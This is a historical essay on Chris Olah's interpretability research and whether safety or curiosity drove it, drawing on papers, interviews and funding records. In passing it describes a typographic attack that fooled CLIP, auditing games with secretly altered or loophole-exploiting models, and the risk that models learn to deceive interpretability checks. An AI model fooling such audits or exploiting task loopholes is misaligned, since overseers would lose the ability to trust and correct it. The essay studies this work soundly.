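*The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, by Olah and his co-authors, had already criticised saliency maps, also on grounds of method. It argued that a single pixel means little by itself and that the usual map covers only one possible answer at a time, and it cited evidence that many of the techniques behind such maps were unreliable. Olah and his co-authors still used the maps, but applied them to the hidden layers, where they could ask whether "floppy ear" had mattered rather than a particular pixel.

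People can use either method for different reasons. A doctor could use a saliency map to avoid a dangerous misdiagnosis, and a biologist could trace circuits because they find them beautiful. People who fear that a network might learn to fool its examiners have a special reason to want to understand the whole mechanism, since deception is easier to miss with a partial view. The 2018 warning could have led Olah to that conclusion, and he began his work on weights the same year. But *Zoom In* doesn't make that argument for circuits, so the timing only suggests a connection.

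### Real harms, then future ones

In 2021, the group's reasons became more practical. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) studied CLIP, an OpenAI model that had learned to match images with text from the internet. It found neurons that respond to the same idea in different forms. One fires for photographs of someone dressed as Spider-Man, drawings of him, and the written word "spider". The paper opens by presenting this as an exciting scientific finding, comparing these neurons with ones that neuroscientists had found in people, including a famous one that responded to the actress Halle Berry.

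The practical reasons come afterwards. CLIP responds to text in images, so people can fool it by writing on objects. When Goh and colleagues put the word "pizza" on a picture of a chihuahua eight times, the model classified it as a pizza with 84% confidence. The best attacks of this type worked 97% of the time and changed only about 7% of the pixels. The researchers also found a neuron that links terrorism with Islam, and described neurons for sensitive subjects as "a warning sign" of many possible biases.

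OpenAI's announcement, *Multimodal Neurons*, went further. It called the attacks "far from simply an academic concern" and suggested that interpretability tools could help people find problems before deploying a model. OpenAI was still deciding whether to release larger versions of CLIP, and hoped that outside research would inform its decision. The announcement also reported a neuron that fires for both dark-skinned people and gorillas. In 2017, Amodei had linked the same sort of failure to artificial general intelligence, but the announcement discussed only the harms that existing systems might do once in use.

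The reasons changed more sharply in December 2021, when Elhage, Nanda and colleagues published *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They applied the approach to transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. They began with very small transformers, and in those with two layers they found parts they called induction heads. When a word appears again, an induction head finds what followed it last time and predicts that the same thing will follow.

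*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* opened by noting that language models such as GPT-3 and Codex were coming into wide use, and argued that as models grow, there is more room for unexpected and sometimes harmful behaviour. It suggested that reverse engineering the models might help people explain known safety problems, find others, and perhaps even anticipate the problems of powerful models not yet built. These are concerns about accidents, and the concern about future models hints at catastrophe without naming it. The scientific ambition remained. Anthropic's summary of the project, *Transformer Circuits*, asked whether people could turn language models into "human-understandable computer programs", and credited the Distill series as the inspiration.

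The table sets out the reasons in seven of the main texts.

| Work | Reasons given | Where they stand | Does safety appear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Feature Visualization* (2017) | Helping people understand networks | Opening and conclusion | No |
| *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) | Confidence, bias, curiosity; later, human oversight | Opening; oversight in the discussion and conclusion | Engineering safety in the opening, accident risk in the discussion and a footnote |
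| Carter and colleagues (2019) | Learning what networks know; confidence, better design and creative tools | Opening; the others in the conclusion | Engineering safety, without the word |
| Olah and colleagues, *Zoom In* (2020) | Founding a new science of networks | Throughout | No |
| Cammarata and colleagues, *Curve Detectors* (2020) | Settling whether neurons are meaningful, as a step to full reverse engineering | Opening | Engineering safety, in passing |
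| Goh and colleagues (2021) | Parallels with the brain; bias and attacks | Opening; bias and attacks mostly later | Engineering safety |
| Elhage and colleagues (2021) | Explaining and anticipating harmful behaviour | Opening | Accident risk, including from future models |

None of the seven papers gives the destruction of civilisation as a reason for the work. Five mention safety in some sense, but only the last gives it as the main reason from the start.

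### Was safety secondary, or did the authors play it down?

This pattern may mean that the group mostly wanted to understand neural networks and mentioned safety when it happened to be relevant. It could also mean that at least some of them cared a great deal about safety but kept it in the background so that machine learning researchers would take them seriously.

The order of the papers is a problem for any simple version of either reading. Olah helped write the text of the 2018 article, which connected interpretability to safety, and two years later he was the main writer of *Zoom In*, which left safety out. He therefore already knew of the connection when he wrote *Zoom In*. If he had discovered safety at some point and given it as his reason from then on, it should also appear in the papers after 2018.

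But both articles appeared in Distill, for much the same readers. Distill had already published the 2018 article, which mentioned "aligned AI systems" and had a footnote on cognitive steganography. Authors determined to hide an embarrassing interest wouldn't have published that, or thanked six people for discussing it. They might still have been more cautious in 2020, when they were asking sceptics to accept that neurons have meanings at all. Readers could enjoy the interfaces in the 2018 article without believing any grand claim.

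Most of the reasons in the table may simply reflect each article's subject. An article about interfaces naturally discusses their uses, including training. *Zoom In* makes claims about what is inside a network, which would be no more likely to be true if AI were dangerous. Goh and colleagues discussed bias because they found it. If this explanation is right, the stated reasons are weak evidence of what motivated the researchers.

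The change in December 2021 is hard to interpret because too many things had changed at once. Olah was by then publishing on Anthropic's own website and no longer needed a journal's approval, which could explain the change if he had played down safety in his earlier papers. But he also had a new employer that presented itself as a safety company, and he was studying language models that the public was starting to use. He had 24 co-authors, none of whom had worked on *Zoom In*. Three of them, Amodei, Brown and Olsson, were among the six people he had thanked in 2018 for conversations about safety. They may have encouraged him to say what he had long believed, or written the introduction themselves.

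The scientific case may also have been part of a plan for safety. When Hubinger recommended *Zoom In* to safety researchers, he connected it to Olah's belief that machine learning should become more like the natural sciences and put understanding first. If Olah held that belief partly because he thought this change would make AI safer, *Zoom In* could have had a safety motive even though it argues only for good science.

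Early drafts of *Zoom In* would help to show whether its authors played safety down or considered it secondary. A deleted paragraph on safety, with a note about how reviewers would react, would be strong evidence that they played it down. Records of Olah's talks might be nearly as useful. Before he published *Zoom In*, he presented its ideas in a keynote at a 2019 workshop on visualisation, informally at two machine learning institutes and a neuroscience centre, and at a private workshop. If he gave safety reasons in private but left them out of the keynote, he was adjusting to his audience. If he talked only about cells and microscopes, even among friends who worried about AI, safety was probably secondary, at least for that work.

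The group's choice of projects could reveal more about its motives than anything in its introductions, but the choices visible in the papers are ambiguous. The group studied InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier that posed no danger, and explained in 2018 that it had picked the model because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful. A curious researcher would start there, but so would a safety researcher who wanted an easy first case. The later articles in the table also don't follow up the group's own proposal to train models with interpretability feedback. Someone working mainly for safety might have tested it, but the risk that the model would learn to fool them was a good safety reason not to. Notes from the team's planning meetings might show which motive guided these choices, particularly if they record a time when the team had to choose between the most beautiful problem and the one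 most useful for safety.

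## How have Olah and his collaborators explained their motives?

On 1 November 2019, four months before *Zoom In* came out with no mention of safety, Evan Hubinger published a long account of how Olah thought interpretability could make advanced AI safer. Hubinger wrote it after a lot of discussion with Olah and posted it on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on making powerful AI do what its developers intend. He wrote that these thoughts hadn't "really been recorded previously". One had appeared in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* the year before, but Hubinger's post was the first full public account.

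### Four ways interpretability might make AI safer

Olah gave Hubinger four answers, and auditing was the most important. Before releasing an AI system, its developers would use interpretability tools to check what it had learned. If it had learned a dangerous substitute for the goal they intended, they could discard it and train another. Olah compared this to a mulligan, a golfer's second try at a bad shot without penalty. Hubinger thought auditing could help a lot, provided that the system wasn't actively trying to deceive the tools.

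Olah's team at OpenAI measured its progress with an "auditing game". One researcher secretly changes a network, for example so that it labels any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another researcher gets only the altered network and must work out what changed without looking at any of the network's mistakes. Olah hoped that people who could do this reliably would also catch real safety problems. The game is better evidence of a safety motive than most of what the group published, because the team spent time on it, though an engineer unconcerned about AI catastrophe might also play it to practice debugging. In a later review of the post describing the game, a reader called DanielFilan was still asking how well the auditors had done.

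The next motive was to help machine learning researchers design models deliberately, since they mostly improve them by trial and error. Olah thought that researchers who understood why a model worked could also foresee how it would fail. He also expected attitudes to change. He suggested that people who have only seen bridges made from heaps of wood may not realise what there is to worry about in building a bigger one, but that once they have watched someone analyse a bridge properly, they notice when that analysis is missing.

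The third answer was the 2018 idea of giving a network feedback on how it reached its decisions. Olah compared this to asking students to show their work.

Olah's last suggestion was "microscope AI", which meant training a network only to make predictions from data and then examining its insides to find out what it had learned. People would use that knowledge to decide what to do themselves. Olah contrasted Google Translate, which gives its users translations, with a tool that would give them all the knowledge about language inside Google Translate. Many people instead expect advanced AI to consist of agents, systems that take actions in the world. Olah agreed that agents would probably outcompete microscope AI, so he was mostly betting on the other three.

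To explain microscope AI, Hubinger quoted the telescope passage from Olah's January 2015 essay, *Visualizing Representations*. Olah had expressed wonder in that passage, but by 2019 the idea had become a proposed way to avoid building dangerous agents. Olah may have had the safety use in mind from the start, but it didn't appear in public until nearly five years after the essay.

Hubinger gives a similar explanation for why Olah founded the journal Distill. Most machine learning researchers build careers by beating records on standard tests. According to Hubinger, Olah wanted Distill to give academic credit for understanding models instead, and so move the whole field towards deliberate design. When Olah explained Distill to 80,000 Hours in 2021, he said that people who wrote excellent explanations got too little credit, and he didn't mention safety. Both accounts could be true, but Olah's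 has better early support, since he had complained to Open Philanthropy in 2015 that researchers had too little incentive to explain things well.

### Could Olah have had this plan in 2013?

Unlike many safety researchers, Olah thought people could understand a neural network completely. According to Hubinger, he imagined turning one into readable code that might be as long as the Linux kernel but would accurately represent what the network does. Olah's confidence came from networks he had studied. He had found that InceptionV1, the group's usual image network, was easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet.

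He explained this with a curve relating how interpretable models are to how capable they are. Very simple models are easy to understand. Somewhat larger ones are confusing, because they don't have the capacity to represent whole concepts and rely on muddled ones. Concepts then become clearer as models improve, until the models reach roughly human ability. Past that point, he guessed, the concepts would stay clear but become increasingly alien. If he was right, interpretability would work up to about the level where people most need it. DanielFilan thought the evidence for this was weak, and didn't expect inspecting every neuron and weight by hand to scale.

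Olah's evidence for the curve came from years of looking inside networks, so the safety case he made in 2019 depended on results he didn't have when he began. In a comment on Hubinger's post, he wrote that he thought nobody in 2013 had expected so much progress on understanding image networks, and that many people had considered it impossible. He added that his own first three years or so had included a lot of false starts. He could still have chosen interpretability in 2013 as a long shot at making AI safer, but not for most of the reasons in Hubinger's post.

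### Would interpretability speed up AI?

Understanding neural networks might also help people build more powerful ones, leaving less time to make them safe. Olah had thought about this objection and accepted that there was a downside. A researcher who only found networks beautiful would have had little need to answer it.

Olah believed the effect of interpretability research depended on whether people who understood their models could design better ones than an automated search could find. If they could, interpretability would speed up AI progress, but it would also move the field to deliberate design, and he expected the benefit to safety to outweigh the harm. If they couldn't, interpretability would do less good, but it wouldn't speed up AI either, and auditing would still be useful.

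Olah thought automated search and trial and error were far ahead of interpretability as ways to improve neural networks. His team had noticed that the neurons in InceptionV1 that detect three-dimensional curves all form in one place, which suggested that adding neurons there might help the network understand shapes. He wrote that someone else had meanwhile added a bunch of layers at random, tried a dozen other tweaks and got much better results. He would have been "a bit more cautious" about making this argument if interpretability had seemed to be speeding up AI at that point.

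He also said that in 2018 he had asked machine learning researchers at leading groups what would make them care about interpretability. Almost all of them wanted it to show them how to improve their models. Olah expected interpretability to grow much faster once it could do that, but also to help make AI more powerful. So by 2019 he saw a risk in the argument most likely to win over his colleagues, which suggests that he cared about safety.

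Hubinger's post doesn't show how likely Olah thought a catastrophe was, or what he thought would cause one. Ben Pace, another reader, wrote that he didn't have a good understanding of why, or whether, Olah's team expected AI to go badly by default. Olah did write that agents trained by reinforcement learning raise "a much wider range of accident concerns" than other models. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also uses the term "accident", and the term doesn't show whether he was thinking about human extinction.

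In the discussion where he confirmed Hubinger's account of his "present views", Olah also said, "I'm probably more motivated by aesthetics than optimism," which seems to put safety second. For almost seven years, he explained, he had been obsessed with what goes on inside neural networks, and he found the partial answers "tantalizingly beautiful". The obsession would therefore have begun in about early 2013, soon after Michael Nielsen introduced him to the subject.

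But Olah was replying to a comment about why some researchers expect to succeed at understanding neural networks and others don't, so he was contrasting beauty with confidence in success, not with safety. A person could badly want to prevent a catastrophe, doubt that their research would help, and keep going through bad months because the work was beautiful. The remark is good evidence that beauty kept Olah going, and it's more believable because he made it on a safety forum, but it doesn't show that he cared more about beauty than about safety.

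### What moved Olah's collaborators?

Olah wanted readers of the Alignment Forum to credit any new ideas to the community around Distill, not to him alone. For example, he said that the thinking of Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen had deeply influenced the idea of microscope AI, and that Nick Cammarata had coined the term.

These credits are better evidence of people's ideas than of their motives. Carter and Nielsen had written a Distill article on using AI to augment human intelligence, and Nielsen was also the main influence on Olah's 2015 hope that AI would extend the human mind. Someone can want that without worrying about accidents. The evidence that Cammarata was interested in safety is slightly stronger, because he coined a name for a kind of advanced AI that wouldn't act in the world, though he may just have liked the metaphor.

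Gabriel Goh is the only one of these collaborators who joined the discussion. When a reader asked what it would mean for readable code to be "faithful" to a neural network, Goh replied that the code should be able to replace the network with no loss of accuracy, and that the team wasn't interested in approximations. He added that they were trying this on a fairly sophisticated image network and making progress. Goh thought safety researchers were worth answering, but he discussed the method and not his reasons for using it.

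Ludwig Schubert and Alexander Mordvintsev didn't take part. Mordvintsev's late-night work on DeepDream suggests that he started out of curiosity, but it is little evidence of what he thought later. Olah's comments give no evidence of Schubert's motives. All of these people may have explained themselves in their own talks or posts, which would be much better evidence than Olah's comments about them. Until someone has gone through those, it would be a mistake to assume that the group shared Olah's motives, particularly since he warned that not everyone around Distill would agree with him about safety.

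### Olah's interviews and talks, 2021 to 2024

Olah gave two long interviews to 80,000 Hours in 2021. In the first, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, began by suggesting that Olah had spent eight years helping to work out how to align AI with human goals. Olah didn't agree or disagree. He said that he had no "very confident take on safety", because he had so often been wrong about it, and that he preferred to study real systems.

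Wiblin then asked what problem the research was meant to solve. Olah said it was the mystery of what goes on inside neural networks, and turned to safety only when Wiblin asked about the benefits of understanding them. He said that testing covers only the situations somebody thought to test, and that a powerful system might do the right thing to get a reward rather than to help. He was particularly worried about safety problems that nobody had yet imagined. He called this "a big part of my motivation" for studying these systems, but immediately rephrased it as how he thought studying them could make things safer. He seems to have slipped, within a sentence, from giving his reason for doing the research to describing one of its benefits.

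He also said that even if AI turned out to be safe, the future could still be "kind of sad", with people living happily in a world they no longer understood. His hope for something better was part of what motivated him. He had expressed a very similar worry at the end of *Visualizing Representations*, that people would surrender whole areas of knowledge to machines. Of the reasons he gave in 2021 for his work, this one and curiosity have the clearest support in his writing from before 2016.

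In the other interview, on his career, Olah told 80,000 Hours that he cared about what goes on inside neural networks "for safety reasons" and also because he found it incredibly crazy and wanted to understand it. He was explaining his current work there. When he described how he had started, he mentioned only his curiosity. The question "really hooked me", he said, and "19-year-old Christopher really wanted to know".

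A later part of the same interview is more revealing, because Olah wasn't trying to explain his motives. He was advising researchers on how to find problems that others undervalue, and said they could either care about something most people don't, such as AI safety or animal welfare, or have an insight most people lack. He put himself largely in the second group, because he believed that people could really understand neural networks with enough effort, and most researchers weren't betting on that. If he thought he had chosen interpretability mainly because he cared about safety, he would more naturally have put himself in the first group.

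In *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, a February 2023 talk at OpenAI, his former employer, Olah (2023) said that his most ambitious goal was to be able to say that a model would never deliberately do some harmful thing in any situation. Researchers would have to show that the model contained no features that could take part in doing it, which they can't do while some of its features remain hidden. He said that the usefulness of the research for safety would probably depend on whether researchers could solve superposition, where a network stores more features than it has neurons.

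Olah then described a motive besides safety. He believed that neural networks were full of beautiful structure for anyone willing to look, and he called this the thing he found "most emotionally motivating about this work", although he admitted that the belief was "only perhaps semi-rational".

Olah gave the same two reasons in November 2024 on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*), in which Fridman interviewed Amodei and then two of his colleagues. Olah described what happens inside neural networks as a really exciting scientific question and also a deep question "for safety reasons". Fridman later asked him about beauty, which Olah had written was one of the field's two goals, along with safety. Olah compared neural networks to living things, saying that evolution follows simple rules and nobody complains that this makes biology boring.

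Fridman also asked whether AI could take over the job of labelling what researchers find inside a network. Olah's team was already using AI for this, but it made him a little suspicious. He warned that this might be his "aesthetic coming in" and that he would try to give Fridman "a rationalization". He said he wanted humans to understand neural networks and didn't quite like the idea of another network understanding them for him. He then argued on safety grounds that an unsafe AI might mislead the people who relied on it to check other AIs. The argument is reasonable, but Olah finished by saying that maybe he was just rationalising. This suggests that he sometimes wants something for its own sake and finds the safety reason afterwards, and he could have done the same with interpretability as a whole without noticing.

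### Did Olah change his story for different audiences?

The table below compares the five occasions.

| Occasion | What Olah said about safety | What he said about curiosity or beauty |
|---|---|---|
| Safety forum, November 2019 | Endorsed Hubinger's account | Motivated him more than optimism did |
| Interview on his research, 2021 | Raised it when asked about benefits | Raised it first |
| Interview on his career, 2021 | A reason for his current work | A reason for his current work, and his only reason for starting |
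| Talk at OpenAI, February 2023 | The main use of the research | The "most emotionally motivating" part |
| Lex Fridman's podcast, November 2024 | Mentioned second | Mentioned first |

Olah gave both safety and beauty as reasons every time. Some of his strongest remarks about beauty were on a safety forum and in a talk about how the research could help safety. This suggests he wasn't telling people what they wanted to hear, because then he would have stressed safety to safety researchers and effective altruists, and beauty to Fridman's general audience.

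This makes his love of the subject easy to believe, but it doesn't prove that beauty mattered more to him than safety. Readers of the Alignment Forum already knew why someone might study interpretability for safety, so beauty was the more interesting thing to add. Olah may also have been recruiting. According to Hubinger, Olah thought interpretability could attract researchers because it fitted traditional scientific virtues. In the 2023 talk, Olah encouraged his listeners to work on superposition. Talking about beauty is a sensible way to recruit people for a safety project, although a recruiter wouldn't need to describe his own belief as semi-rational.

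The difference between these conversations and the group's papers is much bigger. *Zoom In* did not mention safety, while Olah discussed it in all five conversations. But they all took place in November 2019 or later, and most of the audiences were particularly interested in AI safety, so the conversations can't show how he would have explained his motives at a computer vision conference in 2016.

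### How Anthropic's founders remember it

In a March 2022 Future of Life Institute podcast, *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said that people knew the company's seven founders for earlier work such as GPT-3 and DeepDream, but that the founders had also "done a lot of different safety research together". Her examples were *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the group's 2021 paper on multimodal neurons.

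The multimodal neurons paper, which opened with parallels to the human brain, counts as safety research in the engineering sense, and perhaps more broadly, since any method for finding unexpected behaviour might be useful on a dangerous system. Within a year of its publication, though, one of Anthropic's founders was presenting it to listeners interested in existential risk as part of a shared history of safety work. Later historians could easily assume from this that safety was the paper's original purpose. The founder listed DeepDream among the things the team was known for, but not among her examples of safety research.

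Dario Amodei added that all seven founders "think and care a lot about AI safety". He counted interpretability research on image networks as part of the safety work they had done over the years. Amodei was speaking first-hand, as a friend who had known Olah for about a decade, and his account fits what he had said about Olah in 2017, before Anthropic existed. But he was describing seven people together, and he didn't say when any of them had begun to care about safety.

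Amodei told the history again in 2025, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He first explained at length why it is dangerous not to understand AI, covering deception, weapons and the pursuit of power. He then wrote that "for all of the reasons described above" it was overwhelmingly important to find out how models work, and went straight on to Olah's early research. He credited Olah with being unusual in seriously trying to understand everything a network does, but didn't say why Olah began. A reader could easily conclude from the order of the essay that Olah began because of those dangers. Amodei also warned that what he had seen at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had inevitably coloured his views.

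The essay shows that part of the 2019 plan survived. Anthropic had recently run essentially a larger auditing game. A "red team" deliberately gave a model a fault, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and several "blue teams" tried to find it. More than one succeeded, and some of them used interpretability tools. Amodei was much less keen on Olah's idea of training models with feedback from those tools. He wrote that developers should be very hesitant to do this with models they intend to release, because a model could learn to pass the check without being safe. Olah's colleagues were still working on auditing more than five years after the plan, so it's unlikely that the idea was only meant to appeal to Alignment Forum readers.

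A filmed conversation among Anthropic's founders helps explain why the early papers rarely mentioned safety. Amodei recalled that in 2014 there were "some things you couldn't say" in AI research. Another founder had the impression that the field's past disappointments had left researchers afraid of ambitious ideas, and that worrying about safety meant believing AI could become very powerful. Olah distinguished two kinds of caution. Some people are cautious about the harm their work might do, while others think it arrogant to believe an ambitious idea will succeed. He thought the second kind had dominated AI research at the time.

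This explanation is plausible and fits what others wrote about the field in 2016. But it is also convenient, because silence about safety can then count as a sign of social pressure and never as a sign that someone wasn't thinking about it. Olah's early essays, which digress about unthinkable thoughts, also don't seem very inhibited.

A history in which Anthropic's founders studied neural networks for safety's sake from the beginning would help the company with recruits, customers and governments. Amodei told the Lex Fridman Podcast that Anthropic had worked on interpretability because it could make models safer, and that the research had no commercial use for three or four years. He also said that it often attracted people to Anthropic, and that the company lost a competitive advantage when other laboratories set up similar teams. In the 2025 essay, he wrote that Anthropic would try to use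 interpretability to gain a commercial advantage, especially in industries that have to explain their decisions.

If this interest has distorted Olah's memory, it has probably made safety seem more important in the early years than it was. Yet when he described those years in 2021, as one of the company's co-founders, he talked about a question he couldn't get out of his head. This story of a curious teenager agrees with the essays he wrote at the time, and it isn't the one a safety company would be most tempted to invent, though it does have some value to a company that wants to hire scientists.

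### What do Olah's career moves show?

Olah's arrival at Google is weak evidence about whether safety motivated him, because a young researcher with no degree would have had many reasons to accept an internship there. He told 80,000 Hours that Google Brain then had about 30 people, who were generous with their time. He worked on several projects, including some generative models, but mostly tried to understand what was happening inside neural networks. He remembered very few other people doing that, apart from Mordvintsev and, for a while, Matthew Zeiler.

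Olah's move to OpenAI in 2018 looks more like a decision about safety, because OpenAI's founders had set out to build safe AI and Amodei already worked there, but in 2021 Olah gave other reasons. After a few years at Google he had a much clearer and "very idiosyncratic" idea of how to do interpretability research, and he wanted to build a group around it. He also wanted to share results publicly while the work was still going on. He discussed this with Jeff Dean and his own manager, and they all agreed that Google probably wasn't the best place for it. Safety may have helped him choose OpenAI over other laboratories, but he didn't say so. Wanting his own team and the freedom to publish, and having a friend at OpenAI, would be enough to explain the move.

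Olah gave up more when he left OpenAI in December 2020. He had founded its interpretability team, called working there "a really positive and really incredible experience", and had just spent years on a series of articles that was still coming out. He also seems to have left most of his closest collaborators behind, since none of his co-authors on *Zoom In* co-wrote Anthropic's first major interpretability paper a year later. In the Future of Life Institute podcast, Amodei said that the founders wanted an organisation devoted entirely to a single bet on building large models and making them safe. Olah could have kept studying neural networks at OpenAI, so his move suggests that safety was also a motive.

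Olah also had reasons to go that had little to do with safety. Amodei was an old friend, and several of the other founders had worked with Olah at Google or OpenAI. As a founder, he had influence over what the company studied and probably a large financial stake in it.

The change in what Olah studied may be better evidence of his motives than the change of employer. At OpenAI he had worked mainly on InceptionV1, whose neurons were unusually meaningful. At Anthropic he switched to language models. Amodei recalled that they found a few neurons with a clear meaning in these models, but that the vast majority were an "incoherent pastiche" of unrelated words and concepts. Someone looking for beauty would have had an easier time with InceptionV1's curve detectors. The switch makes more sense for someone who wanted to understand the systems most likely to become dangerous. However, language models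 were also the most exciting thing in AI by 2021, and Olah's new company was building them.

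## Did the safety framing come from effective altruism?

People who doubt the founders' safety motives can argue that Olah and his colleagues studied neural networks out of fascination, and took up safety only after effective altruists befriended them and offered money. Dated records can test part of this account, because it requires the researchers' ties to effective altruism to predate their talk of safety. The account holds up fairly well for researchers who joined the field after 2021. For Olah, it remains unproven, as does the alternative that he worried about AI before he met effective altruists.

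The answer depends a lot on what kind of tie to effective altruism the records show. Someone can have effective altruist friends without sharing their priorities, or advise a foundation without taking its money. Membership is the hardest tie to establish, because people can be effective altruists without joining anything.

### Karnofsky's friends and advisors

The earliest known link is the dinner in 2012 or 2013 where Olah told Holden Karnofsky about 3D printing. Karnofsky later led Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk, but he wasn't yet warning people about it then. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, a September 2016 essay published by Open Philanthropy, he recalled first hearing about AI risk in 2007, from people who would later belong to the EA community, and doubting them for years. In 2012 he published a long critique of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI),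 a small non-profit that was trying to make superintelligent machines safe. He changed his mind between 2012 and 2015, partly by talking to friends in machine learning after he moved to San Francisco in 2013. If Olah began to worry about AI in 2012 or 2013, he probably didn't get the idea from Karnofsky.

Karnofsky's change of mind had something to do with interpretability. He had thought that advanced AI might be a tool that gives people information and leaves the decisions to them, and he had guessed that people would generally be able to see how an algorithm reached its answers. As he learned more about deep learning, that kind of transparency came to seem "extremely hard to achieve". So the obscurity of neural networks helped to persuade the future funder that AI was risky. (Olah's later idea of microscope AI resembles Karnofsky's tool, and he may have borrowed from it. But when he described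 its influences in 2019, he named Carter and Nielsen.)

Amodei is a more likely source of early worry about AI safety. MIRI (2016) lists an October 2013 discussion of MIRI's strategy between Karnofsky, Amodei, Steinhardt and two leading figures at MIRI. Olah isn't listed as a participant, but six months later he thanked six people for comments on his first essay about neural networks, including Amodei and Steinhardt. Both had already spent time on how to prevent an AI catastrophe, and it would be a little surprising if neither had ever mentioned it to him.

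In 2015 Open Philanthropy still seems to have consulted Olah more about machine learning than about risk. Its spring conversations with him and his two friends were part of an investigation of machine learning in general. By contrast, Open Philanthropy's *Paul Christiano, PhD Student, Theory of Computing Group* (2015), dated four days after the second of those conversations, came out of an investigation of AI's risks. That August, Open Philanthropy published a report on the same risks that named Amodei and Steinhardt, but not Olah, as scientific advisors with whom it had often discussed the future of AI.

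In the August report, Olah's friend Steinhardt suggested that as automated systems became more complex, "humans may lose the ability to meaningfully understand or intervene in such systems". He thought this could become a loss of sovereignty if the systems took over functions of government. This is close to an argument for interpretability based on catastrophic risk, made ten months before *Concrete Problems*, although Steinhardt didn't connect it to studying neurons.

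By the following spring, Olah had become an advisor too. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (6 May 2016), Karnofsky named Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt as his main technical advisors on the subject, and called them "close friends I've met through GiveWell and effective altruism". This is the clearest early statement connecting Olah to EA, but it is Karnofsky's description of how they met and doesn't show what Olah believed. In a footnote, Open Philanthropy introduced Olah through his work on visualising the "thought process" of neural networks, and didn't mention safety.

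The three friends had been helping Karnofsky estimate when transformative AI might arrive, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Over several months, they and three other young researchers listed the "core open problems", the kinds of reasoning that people could do but machines couldn't yet. The list seemed fairly short to Karnofsky, and many of the problems seemed like they might have overlapping solutions. He reported that the group's views together implied at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years.

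Karnofsky described this work as demanding, highly speculative and unlikely to lead directly to career advancement. Olah's willingness to do it is good evidence that he took very powerful AI seriously before *Concrete Problems* came out. A person can forecast powerful AI without fearing it, and Karnofsky left the risks for a later post. But he announced in the first sentence of this one that those risks would be a major priority for Open Philanthropy that year, so Olah presumably knew what the forecasts were for.

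Six weeks later, when Amodei and colleagues published *Concrete Problems*, Karnofsky wrote that four of the authors were "friends and technical advisors" of Open Philanthropy, but he didn't name them. That September, MIRI identified the four as Olah, Amodei, Christiano and Steinhardt. Open Philanthropy gave the same names when it explained a grant to MIRI, so there's no real doubt that Olah was one of them.

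For that grant, Open Philanthropy had two of the four advisors review each of four MIRI papers in detail, then held a day-long meeting with its advisors to discuss MIRI's work. MIRI was mostly studying the mathematics of ideal reasoning, such as how a machine should assign probabilities to logical statements that would take too long to prove. The advisors generally didn't think that solving these problems was crucial to reducing the risks of AI. There was a strong consensus that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI came from deep learning within 20 years. After discussing the papers with them, Open Philanthropy compared the total output to one to three years' work by an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor. It still recommended $500,000 for MIRI, but decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years.

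Open Philanthropy considered MIRI part of the EA community. The four advisors were therefore telling one EA-linked organisation that they had doubts about another, which suggests they hadn't simply absorbed the movement's views. Olah's opinions are hard to separate from the group's because Open Philanthropy published the reviews without names. It did note that Christiano tended to be the most optimistic. Still, by the middle of 2016 Olah was spending time considering which research might prevent a catastrophe, which is better evidence of concern about catastrophic risk than the cleaning robot in *Concrete Problems*.

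### What did Open Philanthropy pay for?

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended two grants with some connection to the circuits group. The smaller, $25,000, helped fund a prize for clear explanations of machine learning, run in the name of Distill, the journal Olah had co-founded. According to Distill, the prize had an endowment of $125,000, with expected awards of $10,000 each. The other donors were Olah, Greg Brockman, Jeff Dean and the AI company DeepMind. Open Philanthropy also handled the prize's logistics.

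Open Philanthropy's *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning* gives three reasons for the grant. Open Philanthropy hoped to encourage a culture of "deeply and fully understanding how machine learning systems work", which it expected would make undesirable side effects less likely. It wanted to meet researchers who wrote clearly about machine learning, because they might be more open to thinking about AI risk. It also thought clear explanations might make machine learning more interpretable and so reduce the risks of advanced AI, but this was "not a major consideration".

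This money is unlikely to have shaped anyone's motives, since it was meant for the prize winners, Olah was giving his own money to the same fund, and Open Philanthropy estimated a 60% chance that the prize would go ahead just as well without its help. The first reason for the grant is more interesting because it fits Hubinger's later account of why Olah founded Distill. The grant page shows that, in the month the grant was made, a funder with Olah as an advisor already saw Distill as a way to make AI safer by spreading understanding. Distill's staff reviewed the page before it was published, and may have agreed with that reason or only checked the facts.

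The larger grant was $30 million over three years to OpenAI, where Amodei and Christiano worked. Open Philanthropy (2017) said most of the benefit would come from a partnership in which Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its safety and governance work. It disclosed that Amodei and Christiano were its technical advisors and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. It didn't mention interpretability or Olah, who was still at Google.

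Olah joined OpenAI the following year, so Open Philanthropy's money supported his employer while he and his colleagues worked on circuits. But the grant was for OpenAI in general, and it equaled only 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's founding donors had pledged. *Feature Visualization* and *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, which came out before he moved, were Google projects.

The personal ties lasted. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*. This is not evidence of what Olah was thinking at 19, though readers who know it may naturally see his whole career as part of EA.

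### Which came first for Olah?

The table puts the ties in order, along with the milestones in Olah's research.

| Date | Event | Kind of tie | Olah's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 or 2013 | Dinner with Karnofsky and Amodei | Acquaintance | Pitched 3D printing |
| October 2013 | Discussion of MIRI's strategy | Advice | Not on the list |
| April 2014 | First essay on neural networks | None | Author; thanked Amodei and Steinhardt |
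| March and April 2015 | Conversations about machine learning | Advice | Took part, on at least one of the two dates |
| May 2016 | Karnofsky's post on transformative AI | Friendship and advice | Named as friend and advisor |
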